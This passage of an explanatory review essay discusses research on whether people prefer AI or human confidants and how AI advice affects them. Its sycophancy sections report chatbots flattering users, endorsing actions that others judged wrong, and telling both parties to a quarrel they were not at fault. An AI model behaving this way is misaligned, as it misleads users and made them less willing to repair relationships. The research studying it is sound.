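Fear of judgement was thus one of the main predictors of choosing an AI, and it was mostly mistaken, at least about these strangers. Before the conversations, people expected the AI to be 1.32 points less judgemental than a human. Subtracting the improvement in the human's rating and adding the improvement in the AI's leaves a gap of about 0.6 points. This figure is rough because different people talked to each partner, but it suggests the real difference is about half what people expected.

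The listeners had instructions to be supportive, and neither person could be identified. A brother, colleague or neighbour has no such instructions and knows who is speaking. The woman might correctly expect a stranger in an experiment to be kind about her cruel remark and still have good reason to worry about what her family would think.

### Whom people chose next

At the end, the researchers asked people whether they would rather talk to an AI or a human stranger the next time they had a significant emotional experience. Of those who had talked to an AI, 70.1% chose an AI, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. This difference held regardless of which partner people had originally wanted.

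Shi and colleagues call this path dependence, meaning that an earlier choice or experience makes people more likely to take the same path again. They emphasise that talking to an AI may lead people away from other people. But the numbers look different when we compare them with what the same people had wanted beforehand:

| Assigned partner | Wanted an AI beforehand | Chose an AI for next time |
|---|---|---|
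| AI (529 people) | 67.7% | 70.1% |
| Human (415 people) | 62.2% | 45.5% |

The share choosing an AI barely changed among people who talked to an AI, but fell by about 17 percentage points among those who talked to a human. Most of the gap between the groups seems to come from human conversations making people more likely to choose a human. People may have realised that a stranger was less judgemental than they had feared. The questions before and after the conversation differed slightly in wording, and everyone had a conversation between them, so the experiments cannot show how much each kind of conversation changed people's choices. But they offer at least as much evidence that talking to a human increases the preference for humans as that talking to an AI increases the preference for AIs.

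This result qualifies a claim in a companion paper, *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, in which Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue that path dependence is stronger with AI than in human relationships because an AI is always available and reliably responsive. Their claim is plausible in daily life, where a friend may be asleep or busy. In the five-minute conversations, however, both partners were equally available, and path dependence appeared stronger with the human.

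Shi and colleagues also raise the possibility that people who had not got the partner they wanted answered strategically, asking for the opposite of what they hoped to receive. People answered immediately after the conversation, so a longer study was needed to find out whether their preferences stayed changed.

### Twenty-eight days with ChatGPT

For Study 4, the researchers worked with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and analysed a trial in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial's other results, including effects on loneliness and dependence.

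The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three kinds of conversation. One group got a personal topic each day, such as what they were most grateful for. Another got non-personal topics, such as how historical events had shaped modern technology. The third group could discuss anything. The researchers also varied whether people typed or spoke to ChatGPT, and whether its voice was neutral or expressive.

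On the first and last days, participants said whom they would choose for "venting/talking about personal issues". Overall, the share choosing an AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, while the share choosing a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. The change depended on what people had talked about:

| Conversations | Chose an AI, day 1 | Chose an AI, day 28 | Chose a human, day 1 | Chose a human, day 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
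| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Any topic | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |

#### Why humans start so far ahead

About two-thirds of people in Studies 1 to 3 preferred an AI, but before this trial more than four-fifths chose a human. The earlier questions specified a stranger. Here the researchers counted either "human, in-person" or "human, online" as choosing a human, so people could have been thinking of a sister, an old friend or a therapist.

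People could also tick several options, so the shares add up to more than 100%. At least 7.5% of participants chose both an AI and a human on the first day. Allowing several answers makes the question closer to real life, where someone can confide in both, but it makes the results harder to compare with a forced choice, because participants could add AI without having to drop humans from their answer.

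The woman who quarrelled with her brother could therefore answer consistently in both kinds of study. She might prefer an AI to a stranger for a five-minute conversation in an experiment and still prefer her best friend to either.

#### How far preferences moved

The non-personal group also used ChatGPT every day, but its preferences hardly changed, so simply getting used to the program does not explain the change in the other groups. Fang and colleagues had no group that went without AI, which makes it hard to say what a month of chatbot use does overall. The non-personal group is still a useful comparison for the question of whom people would confide in.

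After adjustment for people's initial preferences, the odds of choosing an AI at the end were about three times as high in the personal group as in the non-personal group, and 2.25 times as high in the group that could discuss anything as in the non-personal group. The drop in choosing a human was clearly larger in the personal group than in the non-personal group, but for the group that could discuss anything, the difference could have been due to chance.

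The shift in the any-topic group is still surprising, because few of its conversations were emotional. A language model classified 9.6% of them as emotional support, compared with 43.1% in the personal group. Yet the share choosing an AI rose almost as much in the any-topic group, by 9.5 percentage points compared with 11.6. A few personal conversations, held when the person chooses, may change later choices as much as many conversations on set topics. Alternatively, something other than emotional support may have made the AI more attractive.

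In the companion paper, Shi and colleagues prefer the first explanation. They compare it to a friendship that forms at work when one coworker mentions something personal during a shared task and the other responds warmly. Similarly, someone who asks an AI to draft an apology might reveal how guilty she feels and find its response comforting. The trial's results fit this explanation, but the trial did not test it because the researchers did not follow how individual conversations turned from tasks to feelings.

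They did find that people were more likely to choose an AI at the end if they had often shared problems with ChatGPT, or if it had often validated their feelings or expressed empathy. These are correlations. People who were warming to ChatGPT would tell it more, which would give it more feelings to validate.

#### Who was left at the end

The groups already differed on the first day, when 31.6% of the personal group chose an AI, compared with 20.2% of the non-personal group. Random assignment would very rarely produce a gap this large with roughly 330 people in each group.

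One possible reason is that many people dropped out or did not meet the requirements, leaving only 981 of the 2,539 who enrolled in the final analysis. People who disliked discussing their private lives with a chatbot had more reason to leave the personal group than the group discussing history and technology, so those who stayed in the personal group may have been more open to AI.

The researchers adjusted for the starting preferences of the people who stayed. If that group's preference for AI had been unusually high at the start by chance, it would be expected to fall rather than rise, so the main result looks robust. But no adjustment can include the people who left, and some may have left because the conversations put them off AI. The shift among everyone who enrolled could therefore be smaller.

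Even in the group that changed most, more people chose a human (72.3%) than an AI (43.2%) after a month of personal conversations. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only what people said they would do, so those who added AI to their answers may still call their friends just as often.

### Sharing good news

Shi and colleagues compared a whole human conversation with a whole AI conversation, so the partners differed both in what they wrote and in whether they were human. Folk, Yu and Dunn varied these two factors separately in *Can Chatbots Ever Provide More Social Connection Than Humans?* In their first two experiments, 801 people shared good news with a partner who responded either supportively or less supportively. Some believed the partner was a chatbot, and others believed it was a human.

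People's feelings afterwards depended on how the partner responded, but not on whether they thought it was human. Rubin and colleagues, by contrast, found a label penalty. The difference may have to do with the kind of news people shared. Someone who has just been promoted mainly wants the listener to be pleased for her, whereas someone in distress may want to know that the listener truly understands.

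In another experiment (N = 201), participants felt more socially connected after a supportive conversation with ChatGPT than after a conversation with a less supportive human. Folk's (2021) thesis, *Is a good bot better than a mediocre human?*, had reported the same pattern in an earlier version of this research, along with more rapport and a better mood. These results show that a responsive chatbot can do better than an unresponsive person, but not how it would compare with an equally responsive one.

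That is still a realistic comparison for many people. If the woman's friend answers her message with "oh no, that's rough" while watching television, a chatbot's full attention may well feel better. But she also learns something about the friendship from her friend's indifference to one message, which she can't do from a chatbot's enthusiasm.

The last experiment, with 401 people, suggested that the benefits of talking to a chatbot rather than a human may shrink when the chatbot claims to be too much like a human. This might also have affected the results for Kleinert and colleagues' AI partners, which claimed a home town and a subject of study even when labelled as AI. Elizabeth Dunn's group has since compared a chatbot with a human peer over a longer period, as described in UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026).

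### Imagined and real conversations in earlier research

The review by Zhou and colleagues, which found no average difference in self-disclosure, also compares how people experience interacting with a machine and with a human. Its meta-analyses draw on 146 studies. People were about equally satisfied with the two. The average difference was 0.085 in the machine's favour, with a confidence interval from −0.12 to 0.29. They were also about equally willing to interact with each again. The evidence on enjoyment was too weak to show whether there was a difference.

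Results varied across the satisfaction studies far more than chance would produce, so an average difference near zero does not mean that people are always equally satisfied with humans and machines. In games and other situations where the partners were opponents, people were more satisfied with a machine, by 0.49 standard deviations. When the partners cooperated, there was no clear difference. People may find losing or haggling less unpleasant when their opponent is a machine. A supportive conversation is cooperative, so this advantage should not apply to it.

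In the review's most relevant result for Shi and colleagues' work, people who only read a description of an interaction and imagined themselves in it rated the machine much lower than a human on qualities such as rapport and empathy, by 0.71 standard deviations. When people actually interacted with a partner, the difference was almost zero (0.08 in the machine's favour).

This resembles what happened when people who had wanted a human talked to an AI and found it more supportive than they had expected. It also suggests that experiments in which people only imagine a consultation, such as Alsaad and colleagues' comparison of a doctor and a chatbot, may measure what people expect of machines more than how they react to them.

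However, only five studies in this part of the review used imagined interactions, while twelve used real ones. Machines did especially badly in the three studies that measured whether the partner seemed committed to a customer's needs. If those three were among the five, what they measured could explain some of the apparent effect of imagining the interaction.

These results, like those on disclosure, come from older machines that behaved much like the human partners. But in Shi and colleagues' conversations, the AI wrote nearly four times as many words per message as the human listeners. People could have responded to that extra attention as well as to knowing they were talking to an AI.

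## Whether the better-rated reply does the person more good

A good reply to the woman who quarrelled with her brother would leave her better off. She might be on speaking terms with him again, or at least know what she wants to say. In most of these experiments, participants give their ratings too early to capture that, right after reading a reply or finishing a conversation. Nobody asks a month later whether the woman apologised, or hears her brother's account of the quarrel.

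People are also not especially good at recognising useful advice. They are more likely to follow an adviser who seems expert, but Scientific American's *Please Don’t Take Moral Advice from ChatGPT* describes experiments with a word-search game in which players coached by top scorers did no better than those coached by low scorers. In another study, students expected a factual profile of a speed-dating partner to help them predict how the date would go, but those who read another student's account of the experience predicted more accurately.

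Ratings can also rise when the adviser stays the same. In the five-day study by Akbulut and colleagues, they rose even for a chatbot that had no memory of earlier days. People may have learned to use it better, or grown used to it.

### Two to three weeks after the advice

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) looked at what people did after the conversation. Most of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. In July 2025, a broadly representative sample of 2,302 UK adults talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Participants were randomly assigned to nine groups. Eight discussed a personal problem with health, work or relationships, and the ninth, the control group, discussed a hobby or interest. About 95% of participants answered further questions two to three weeks later.

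By then, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group. The share was 77.7% when GPT-4o had personal information about the participant and 73.6% when it did not. People were about as likely to follow advice with serious or lasting consequences as advice with trivial ones. Even among those with the most severe problems, 62% said they had followed the advice.

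The researchers combined questionnaires on mood, anxiety, depression, sleep and other matters into one well-being score. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower than those who had discussed a hobby. At follow-up, the difference was −0.02 (95% interval −0.07 to 0.04). Such scores normally have a standard deviation of about 1, so any benefit at follow-up was probably very small. The two groups also gave similar answers when asked whether the advice they had followed made them feel better.

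People who said they had followed the advice reported better well-being than people who said they had not. But this was equally true of the hobby group, so the difference may reflect the kind of person who follows advice, or who tells researchers they did, more than any effect of the advice. Nobody checked what participants had done.

The trial does not show that the advice was useless. The control group also had a pleasant talk with a chatbot, which often gave them suggestions about their hobbies. No group talked to a human adviser, and none went without a conversation, so Luettgau and colleagues could not tell whether either chatbot conversation was better than those alternatives. A measure of general well-being can also miss the benefit of advice on one problem, since the woman could make peace with her brother without sleeping any better.

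The trial did not find much harm either. Between 6% and 8% of participants in each group got noticeably worse on a short measure of depression or anxiety, whatever they had talked about. A filter replaced replies that it flagged as harmful, and the researchers estimate that only 22 participants would have seen such a reply without it. These findings may not apply to people in severe distress who talk to a chatbot for hours, or to ordinary GPT-4o, which does not include the filter.

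In an exploratory analysis, people were more likely to follow the chatbot's advice the more it had flattered them. This is only a correlation, but other researchers have varied flattery directly.

### When the reply takes the user's side

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to flatter its users or agree with them too readily. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured it in 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. They tested the models with ordinary requests for advice, statements about harmful acts such as forging a signature, and posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. In every post they chose, the forum had decided that the poster was in the wrong.

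One poster had hung rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top human reply explained that visitors to such a park are supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o did not find the poster at fault and called the intention to clean up "commendable", The Decoder reports.

On average, the models endorsed users' actions "49% more often" than humans did. This figure appears to be an average gap in percentage points, not a ratio. For ordinary requests, people endorsed the action 39% of the time and the models about 87%, a gap of 48 points. For the Reddit posts, the models endorsed the author in 51% of cases, and the human rate was zero because of how the researchers picked the posts.

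They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, they spent eight rounds of live chat discussing a real conflict from their own past with a model that did one or the other. The table shows how much the endorsing replies changed each answer, on scales from 1 to 7:

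| | First experiment (imagined) | Second experiment (imagined) | Third experiment (own conflict) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Willingness to return to the same adviser | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Repairing the relationship meant apologising, trying to improve the situation or changing one's own behaviour. Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the conflict, in which half of those who had received endorsement apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of those who had received criticism.

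The replies that people rated higher therefore made them less willing to reconcile. If the woman's chatbot tells her that her cruel remark was understandable, she may give the reply the highest rating and never call her brother.

The second experiment also varied whether the replies were labelled as coming from a person or an AI. An AI wrote all of them, but participants rated them higher and trusted them more when they thought a person had written them. The label made no detectable difference to how much the replies changed participants' views of the conflict. People can mark down a reply because it comes from an AI and still be swayed by it, so marking it down offers little protection against bad advice.

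#### How far the result goes

Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement with criticism and left out neutral replies because they found that people often took them as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people more willing to apologise, not from flattery making them less willing. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, the paper behind the three-week experiment on flattering AI, reports another study of 1,099 people that included a neutral AI. After one conversation, people who had talked to the flattering AI did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than those who had talked to the neutral one.

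Being less willing to apologise is also not always a mistake. The first two experiments used dilemmas from forum posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, so there was some reason to think an apology was due. Nobody had judged the conflicts in the live chats, so some participants may have had nothing to apologise for, or good reason to keep their distance from the other person.

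### Both sides of the same quarrel

An adviser who hears only one side of a quarrel may be misled even without wanting to flatter anyone. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, tested this with 1,000 conflicts from the same forum. They gave chatbots two versions of each conflict, one by the original author and one told from the other person's side. The chatbot had to say, without explaining, whether the person asking was in the wrong. They counted how often it told both people that they were not.

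They tested four models from spring 2026, both on the websites that ordinary users visit and through the programming interface (API) that most researchers use:

| Model | Cleared both sides, website | Cleared both sides, API |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 20.9% | 11.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38.3% | 22.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 43.0% | 82.3% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 44.6% | 20.4% |

On these websites, the models told both people they were not at fault in between a fifth and almost half of the conflicts. The woman and her brother could each describe the quarrel to ChatGPT and both hear that they were not to blame. For three of the four models, tests through the API would have made the problem look about half as large as it was for ordinary users.

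Klem and Peters did not give the same pairs of stories to people. People who heard each version separately might also find neither side at fault, because a sympathetic stranger, unlike a friend who knows the brother, has little to go on besides one person's account.

*ChatGPT Giving Relationship Advice* (Hou, Leach and Huang, 2024) tested an early ChatGPT on 13,138 Reddit posts about intimate relationships. The model's judgements differed considerably from people's, and it contradicted itself when given the same query again. The 2026 models seem steadier. Klem and Peters put each conflict to the websites three times, and in 91.4% of cases the chatbot either cleared both sides every time or never did. Hou and colleagues used a different measure, but this result suggests that a chatbot's verdict now depends less on chance and more on who is telling the story.

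### Disagreeing kindly

People can rate a gentle reply higher for reasons other than flattery. Isley, Gaebler and colleagues point out in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) that under some measures, any reply that acknowledges the user's feelings or softens its criticism counts as sycophantic. A tactful friend does both while telling someone they were wrong. Psychologists call this receptiveness, which means showing that one has considered another person's view, whether or not one agrees.

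To separate the two, the researchers had GPT-5.6 Terra rewrite the forum's top human comments on posts where the poster was in the wrong, making the comments more receptive. The rewritten comments reached the same verdict as the originals in 97.9% of cases but scored much higher on the measures of sycophancy. When 200 people compared original replies with rewritten ones that still told the poster they were in the wrong, they rated the rewritten human comments 1.50 points higher than the originals on a seven-point scale. Rewriting a chatbot's replies in the same way raised their ratings by only 0.13 points, probably because those replies were already tactful.

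Tact may thus account for part of the AI's lead in blind ratings. Length cannot explain the result, because rewriting added fewer than seven words to the human comments on average. It might have played a role when Kumar and colleagues had an AI polish human advice. Participants who thought the author was in the wrong also preferred the receptive versions, so they were not simply siding with the author.

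Participants also expected the author to be more likely to listen to the receptive reply. If they are right, a tactful reply does more good than a harsh one with the same verdict. But the participants were bystanders making a prediction, and Isley and colleagues did not test whether any author listened.

Their objection applies mainly to measures of tone. Cheng and colleagues measured whether a reply endorsed what the user had done, and Klem and Peters counted only verdicts, so neither result comes from mistaking politeness for agreement. Isley and colleagues also found that telling a model to be more receptive can make it more likely to agree with the user. Having the model form its own judgement first largely prevented this.

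### Weeks of conversations

Regular use might increase the good or harm a flattering chatbot does. In the three-week experiment, people had up to 12 conversations about mistakes they might be making, such as ending a friendship or neglecting their sleep. Those with the flattering AI consistently found it more understanding and helpful than those with a neutral one did, and felt better after each conversation. By the end, though, they felt no more understood by other people and were no more open to the possibility that they were wrong.

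They were also slightly less satisfied with their real social lives, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 in the neutral group (*d* = 0.20), although they spent as much time with others. The researchers suggest that participants found other people less satisfying after an AI had understood them almost as well as people do. The effect is small, and satisfaction was an exploratory measure.

People may choose the flattering AI anyway. In a separate experiment, 500 people talked briefly to a flattering, a neutral and a challenging AI without knowing which was which. When asked which they would like to continue with, 54.6% picked the flattering one. Those who picked it tended to say it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

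#### Loneliness and dependence over 28 days

The 28-day trial in which people became more willing to confide in an AI after personal conversations also measured how they were doing. Fang and colleagues asked the 981 participants about loneliness, time spent with other people, and emotional dependence on the chatbot, meaning how much they felt they needed it and how distressed they would be without it. The table shows differences at the end, after adjustment for people's starting scores and for how long they used the chatbot each day:

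| Comparison | Loneliness (1 to 4) | Emotional dependence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Personal topics, compared with any topic | +0.03 | −0.06 |
| Neutral voice, compared with text | −0.04 | −0.07 |
| Expressive voice, compared with text | −0.03 | −0.11 |

These differences are all statistically significant but tiny on scales of this length. People who talked about personal topics ended up very slightly lonelier and slightly less dependent than those who could discuss anything. So becoming more willing to confide in an AI did not come with greater dependence on it, at least within a month.

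The amount of use mattered more. People used the chatbot for about five minutes a day on average, but some averaged almost half an hour. Those who spent more time with it were lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more at the end, even after adjustment for their starting levels. The link was strongest for dependence. The apparent advantages of voice also faded with heavy use, and heavy users of the neutral voice socialised less than heavy users of text.

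Participants decided for themselves whether to spend half an hour a day, so these links may run either way. Someone whose friends moved away during the month, for example, might become lonelier and talk to ChatGPT more as a result. Loneliness and socialising both fell slightly across the whole trial, but there was no chatbot-free group for comparison, so the season or the holidays may have been the cause.

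### Whether friends would do better

All this evidence is about AI, and people might reasonably object that nobody holds friends to the same standard. Few researchers have followed people for weeks after they took a friend's advice to see whether they were happier or had made peace with anyone. Three-quarters of participants followed GPT-4o's advice and were no better off than people who had talked about hobbies, but the same might be true of advice from a friend.

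Friends may flatter too. In another experiment from the same paper as the three-week study, 228 people described a personal situation and rated what they would want from a conversation about it, either with someone close to them or with an AI. Those who imagined talking to someone close gave much more weight to understanding and care (*d* = 0.77), and to validation and recognition of their strengths (*d* = 0.64). A friend who wants to please has reason to take the woman's side against her brother. The Reddit users whose verdicts Cheng and colleagues used had no friendship to protect, so they were probably blunter than most friends would be. The difference in flattery between AI and friends could therefore be much smaller than the difference between AI and Reddit users.

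Human advice shares another of AI's faults. The University of Bath's *Why mental health advice often adds to your to-do list* (2025) describes research in which both people and chatbots were far more likely to suggest doing something extra, such as yoga or journaling, than giving something up.

But a friend will probably hear how things turned out and can change her advice. Confiding in her can also bring the two of them closer, as Scientific American notes, even if her advice is poor. In the longer study by Elizabeth Dunn's group, even texting with a stranger, who offers far less than a friend, eased loneliness more than a chatbot did.

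For a direct test, researchers would randomly assign people in the middle of a quarrel to talk it over with a friend or a chatbot, then ask both parties to the quarrel a month later how they were getting along. They would also have to ask participants about their relationship with the friend they talked to, since the conversation may bring the two closer even if the advice doesn't help resolve the quarrel.

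## Why disclosure, ratings and choice point different ways

If the woman who quarrelled with her brother tells a chatbot about her cruel remark, prefers its reply to her friend's and still asks a person next time, she may not be contradicting herself. She may want different things at different moments, or she may be wrong about what chatbots or people are like. Her example also may not fully describe any one person, because it combines experiments in which different people each did one of these things.

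Five explanations cover most of what researchers have suggested. Several can be partly true at once, so it helps to look for findings that contradict each one.

### Safety from judgement and the wish for care

People may want to be safe from judgement, which favours a machine, and also want somebody to care about them, which favours a person. If so, we would expect them to tell a machine more than a person when they are ashamed of something, and an AI label to lower ratings of warmth more than other ratings. We would also expect them to choose a human when comfort matters more to them than avoiding judgement.

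The service members who reported more symptoms to a virtual interviewer fit this, as does the experiment by Yin, Jia and Wakslak, in which the AI label lowered ratings of connection almost three times as much as ratings of accuracy. The reasons Rubin and colleagues' participants gave for waiting for a human also fit. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, they expected a human to understand them better, share their feelings, care more and make them less lonely. Those who took the AI's immediate reply mostly wanted speed or were curious.

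Some participants chose to wait for a human to read their account, even though they would get no reply. This is the clearest sign that people want something from a human that ratings of replies can't measure, since there was no reply to rate. Hebrew University's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* (2025) reports that participants were willing to wait days or weeks for a human's response.

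The explanation fits individuals less well. If everyone felt both pulls, most people would expect an AI to be safer and a human to be more caring. But in Shi and colleagues' studies, people who preferred the AI expected nearly as much support from it as from a human, and people who preferred the human did not expect a human to judge them more than the AI would. People seem to differ in which of the two they want more than they feel torn between them. *Digital Confessions* also found that feeling safer doesn't reliably make people disclose more.

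This explanation also fits any result too easily. Whichever source someone picks, we can say afterwards that safety or care must have mattered more to them. To test the explanation, researchers have to measure or vary what people want before they choose.

### Effort and sincerity

A second possibility is that people value human attention because it takes effort to give. Economists and biologists call this a costly signal, meaning one that is credible because it is hard to fake.

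Anat Perry, who worked on Rubin and colleagues' experiments, develops the idea in *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026). She proposes that human empathy changes what we expect from a relationship, including how close it will be and whether the person will stand by us later. She also proposes that empathy does this less well when it takes little effort, is automated or is outsourced.

An invented example shows how. Suppose the woman thinks a friend is equally likely to be devoted to her or merely polite. A devoted friend would send a long, thoughtful letter 80% of the time, and a polite one 20% of the time. If a letter arrives, the chance that the friend is devoted rises from 50% to

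0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 80%.

If both friends have ChatGPT, and the polite one sends such a letter 70% of the time because it takes a minute, the chance after a letter arrives is only 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.7) = 53%. The letter may be just as comforting to read, but she learns almost nothing about her friend from it. This would explain why Rubin and colleagues' participants gave lower ratings to supposedly human replies when they suspected that AI had helped. Perry (2026), in *The Predictive Value of Empathy or Why We Devalue Empathy From AI*, also describes experiments that varied how much effort the storyteller and the responder made. Perceived human effort strongly predicted empathy, trust and support.

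The main evidence against this explanation is that Wenger and colleagues' participants thought the AI's replies showed more effort than the humans', yet chose the human more often. If people simply wanted the reply that seemed to take more effort, they would have chosen the AI more often.

But those ratings may only reflect how much work the text seemed to take, whereas the theory is about what its author sacrificed. A better question might have been "What did the responder give up to write this?" Apparent effort raised ratings more when the author was human, which also helps the theory.

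The theory fits less well with who wrote the human replies. In the first three studies, strangers had written them in advance for nobody in particular, so participants could learn nothing from them about a future relationship. In the fourth, an online worker wrote a reply specially for each participant who had asked for a human. If people want someone to make an effort for them, their preference for a human should have been stronger in that study, but it was about the same as in the others. Perhaps people carry over a habit from real friendships, but then the theory explains where the preference came from and not why it varies.

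### A general aversion to AI

Wenger and colleagues consider it possible that people prefer a human for almost any task, not just emotional support. The 2026 review *AI-Generated Empathy* also points to a general mistrust of algorithms, according to APS Observer's *Teaching* column.

People seem to have a mild general aversion to AI. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, pooled 440 results from 76,142 people on how consumers respond to AI and found an average aversion of *d* = 0.21. Rubin and colleagues' basic experiment on empathic replies found a label penalty of 0.34. General aversion could account for more than half of that penalty if the two numbers were comparable. But the pooled average covers many kinds of product and question, and Zehnle and colleagues found that the aversion varied with the domain and with what researchers called the AI.

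A uniform aversion to AI can't explain two findings. In Rubin and colleagues' experiments, the AI label hardly changed ratings of replies that only showed understanding, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute. Osborne and Bailey's participants slightly preferred an AI for advice on technology.

Another meta-analysis, covering more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants, may explain this variation better. MIT's *How we really judge AI* describes its central claim that people prefer AI only when they think it is more capable than a human and that the task doesn't need to take account of them personally. MIT Sloan gives sales forecasts and dating a painting as cases where people tend to prefer AI. A family quarrel fails the second condition, since most people think their own family is unlike other families. On this view, someone reading a stranger's letter could prefer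 ChatGPT's reply to a human's, because she has nothing personal at stake, and still not want ChatGPT to handle her own quarrel.

#### Moral objections

Some people may avoid AI because they think using it is wrong. Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026) reproduces a summary of research on this. The researchers analysed 69,890 news headlines from 2018 to 2024 and found that moral language was slightly more common about AI than about vaccines and genetically modified food. In surveys of Americans, a majority of those who opposed AI said they would still oppose it if it proved safe and beneficial. Their attitudes to AI in art, chatbots, legal work and romantic companionship were also correlated, which suggests they may come from one general moral view.

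Someone with such a view could admit that an AI's reply was better and still refuse to use the AI, which would match the split between ratings and choices. But *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, the paper behind the summary, reports that most participants do not oppose using AI. The abstract of an earlier version reports that most opponents of AI art, AI companionship and legal AI disregarded risks and benefits, so ordinary chatbots appear to be the exception.

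The card-deck studies allow a rough estimate of how many people refuse AI altogether. In Study 3, 13 of the 195 students never picked the AI in 16 trials. If every student had picked the human with the average probability of 62.1%, the expected number would be

195 × 0.621¹⁶ ≈ 0.1.

So almost all of the 13 probably had a settled objection, or at least a settled habit. The published sample sizes imply that five of 152 people in Study 1 also never picked the AI, while everyone in Study 2 picked it at least once. No participant in these three studies always picked the AI. Moral refusal may therefore explain the choices of a few per cent of people, but not the mild preference for a human among the rest, who picked the AI fairly often.

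Neither a general aversion to AI nor a moral objection to it easily explains Shi and colleagues' finding that most people preferred an AI to a human stranger. Those participants also said they were more willing to share their experience with the AI, or more comfortable doing so, by about half a standard deviation.

### Wrong forecasts

People may choose a human because they expect too little of AI. If so, they should think better of AI after trying it and choose it more often.

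The results support the first half of that prediction. Before their conversations, participants in Shi and colleagues' study expected a human to be 0.79 points more supportive than an AI. If we add the change in each rating after the conversations, the AI's rating is about 0.4 points higher, although different people talked to the human and the AI.

Choices moved much less. The regression that predicted people's initial choices can give a rough idea of how much their better opinion of the AI should have mattered. If the gains of 1.07 points for support and 0.52 for freedom from judgement affected choices as strongly as the same beliefs did beforehand, the log odds of choosing an AI should have risen by

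1.18 × 1.07 / 1.84 + 0.81 × 0.52 / 1.86 ≈ 0.91.

The numbers 1.84 and 1.86 convert points on the scale into standard deviations. With this conversion, the share choosing an AI should have risen from 67.7% to about 84%, or perhaps nearer 80%, because the same shift moves people with firm preferences less. It rose only to 70.1%.

The regression compares different people, so it may overestimate the effect of one person changing her mind. People revised their opinion of the AI considerably but hardly changed whom they wanted next. Wenger and colleagues' participants also kept choosing the human after reading many AI replies that they liked better. Correcting a forecast changes some people's choices, as in Böhm and colleagues' last experiment, but most people in that experiment and in the 28-day trial still chose a human.

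### Differences between the studies

Disclosure, ratings and choice may also point different ways partly because the answers being compared vary in who gave them, which human they were about and what the trouble was. If so, the results should differ less when the same people answer questions about the same human and the same trouble.

The results depend on which human the AI is compared with. Shi and colleagues' participants mostly preferred an AI to a stranger, but when a question left "human" undefined, more than four-fifths chose a human. The results also depend on who does the rating, since outside readers favoured replies labelled as AI more than recipients did. According to the APS Observer column, the most common design among the 23 studies in the 2026 review had separate raters judge replies to written descriptions of people who needed support. *Not all AI is created equal* argues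 that resistance to AI is "often an artifact of how researchers study it". Only 67 of its 440 results measured behaviour, so it mostly pools people's answers to questions.

The word "empathy" can also mislead because it has several meanings. The Association for Psychological Science describes the jingle fallacy, the assumption that two things are the same because they have the same name.

Even the AI's higher blind ratings may depend on what researchers compare. Mark Thornton, a psychologist at Dartmouth College, argues in *Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI* that these ratings reflect the wisdom of the crowd. In 1906, Francis Galton found that when hundreds of people at a livestock fair guessed an animal's weight, their guesses varied widely but the average was remarkably close. A language model draws on what vast numbers of people have written to comfort each other, and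 leaves out much of what makes one person's attempt clumsy. If Thornton is right, an AI should do well against an average writer and less well against a very good one. The AI's lead did shrink when Wenger and colleagues used better human replies. The type of writing seems to matter too. Festor and colleagues describe a study in which readers found human-written stories more empathic than AI-written ones, regardless of who they thought the author was.

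However, different samples and questions can't explain the whole split. In Howe and colleagues' surveys, more than half of the participants judged ChatGPT's reply better but, in the same survey, wanted a human for their own dilemma. Wenger and colleagues found the same combination in people who had chosen a source and then rated its replies. Yin and colleagues assigned labels at random, so differences between the people who saw each label can't explain the label penalty.

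The table compares the explanations. "Open" means that the explanation is compatible with the finding but gives no particular reason to expect it.

| Finding | Safety and care | Effort and sincerity | General aversion | Wrong forecasts | Differences between studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People sometimes tell a machine more about shameful things | Fits | Open | Does not fit | Open | Fits in part |
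| Readers rate AI replies higher when the source is hidden | Open | Open | Open | Open | Fits in part |
| An AI label lowers ratings of care and connection most | Fits | Fits | Does not fit | Open | Fits in part |
| People see more effort in AI replies but choose humans | Open | Does not fit without changes | Fits | Open | Fits in part |
| Most people prefer an AI to a stranger for a live conversation | Fits | Does not fit | Does not fit | Does not fit | Fits |
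| People keep choosing humans after AI replies they liked better | Fits | Fits | Fits | Does not fit | Does not fit |

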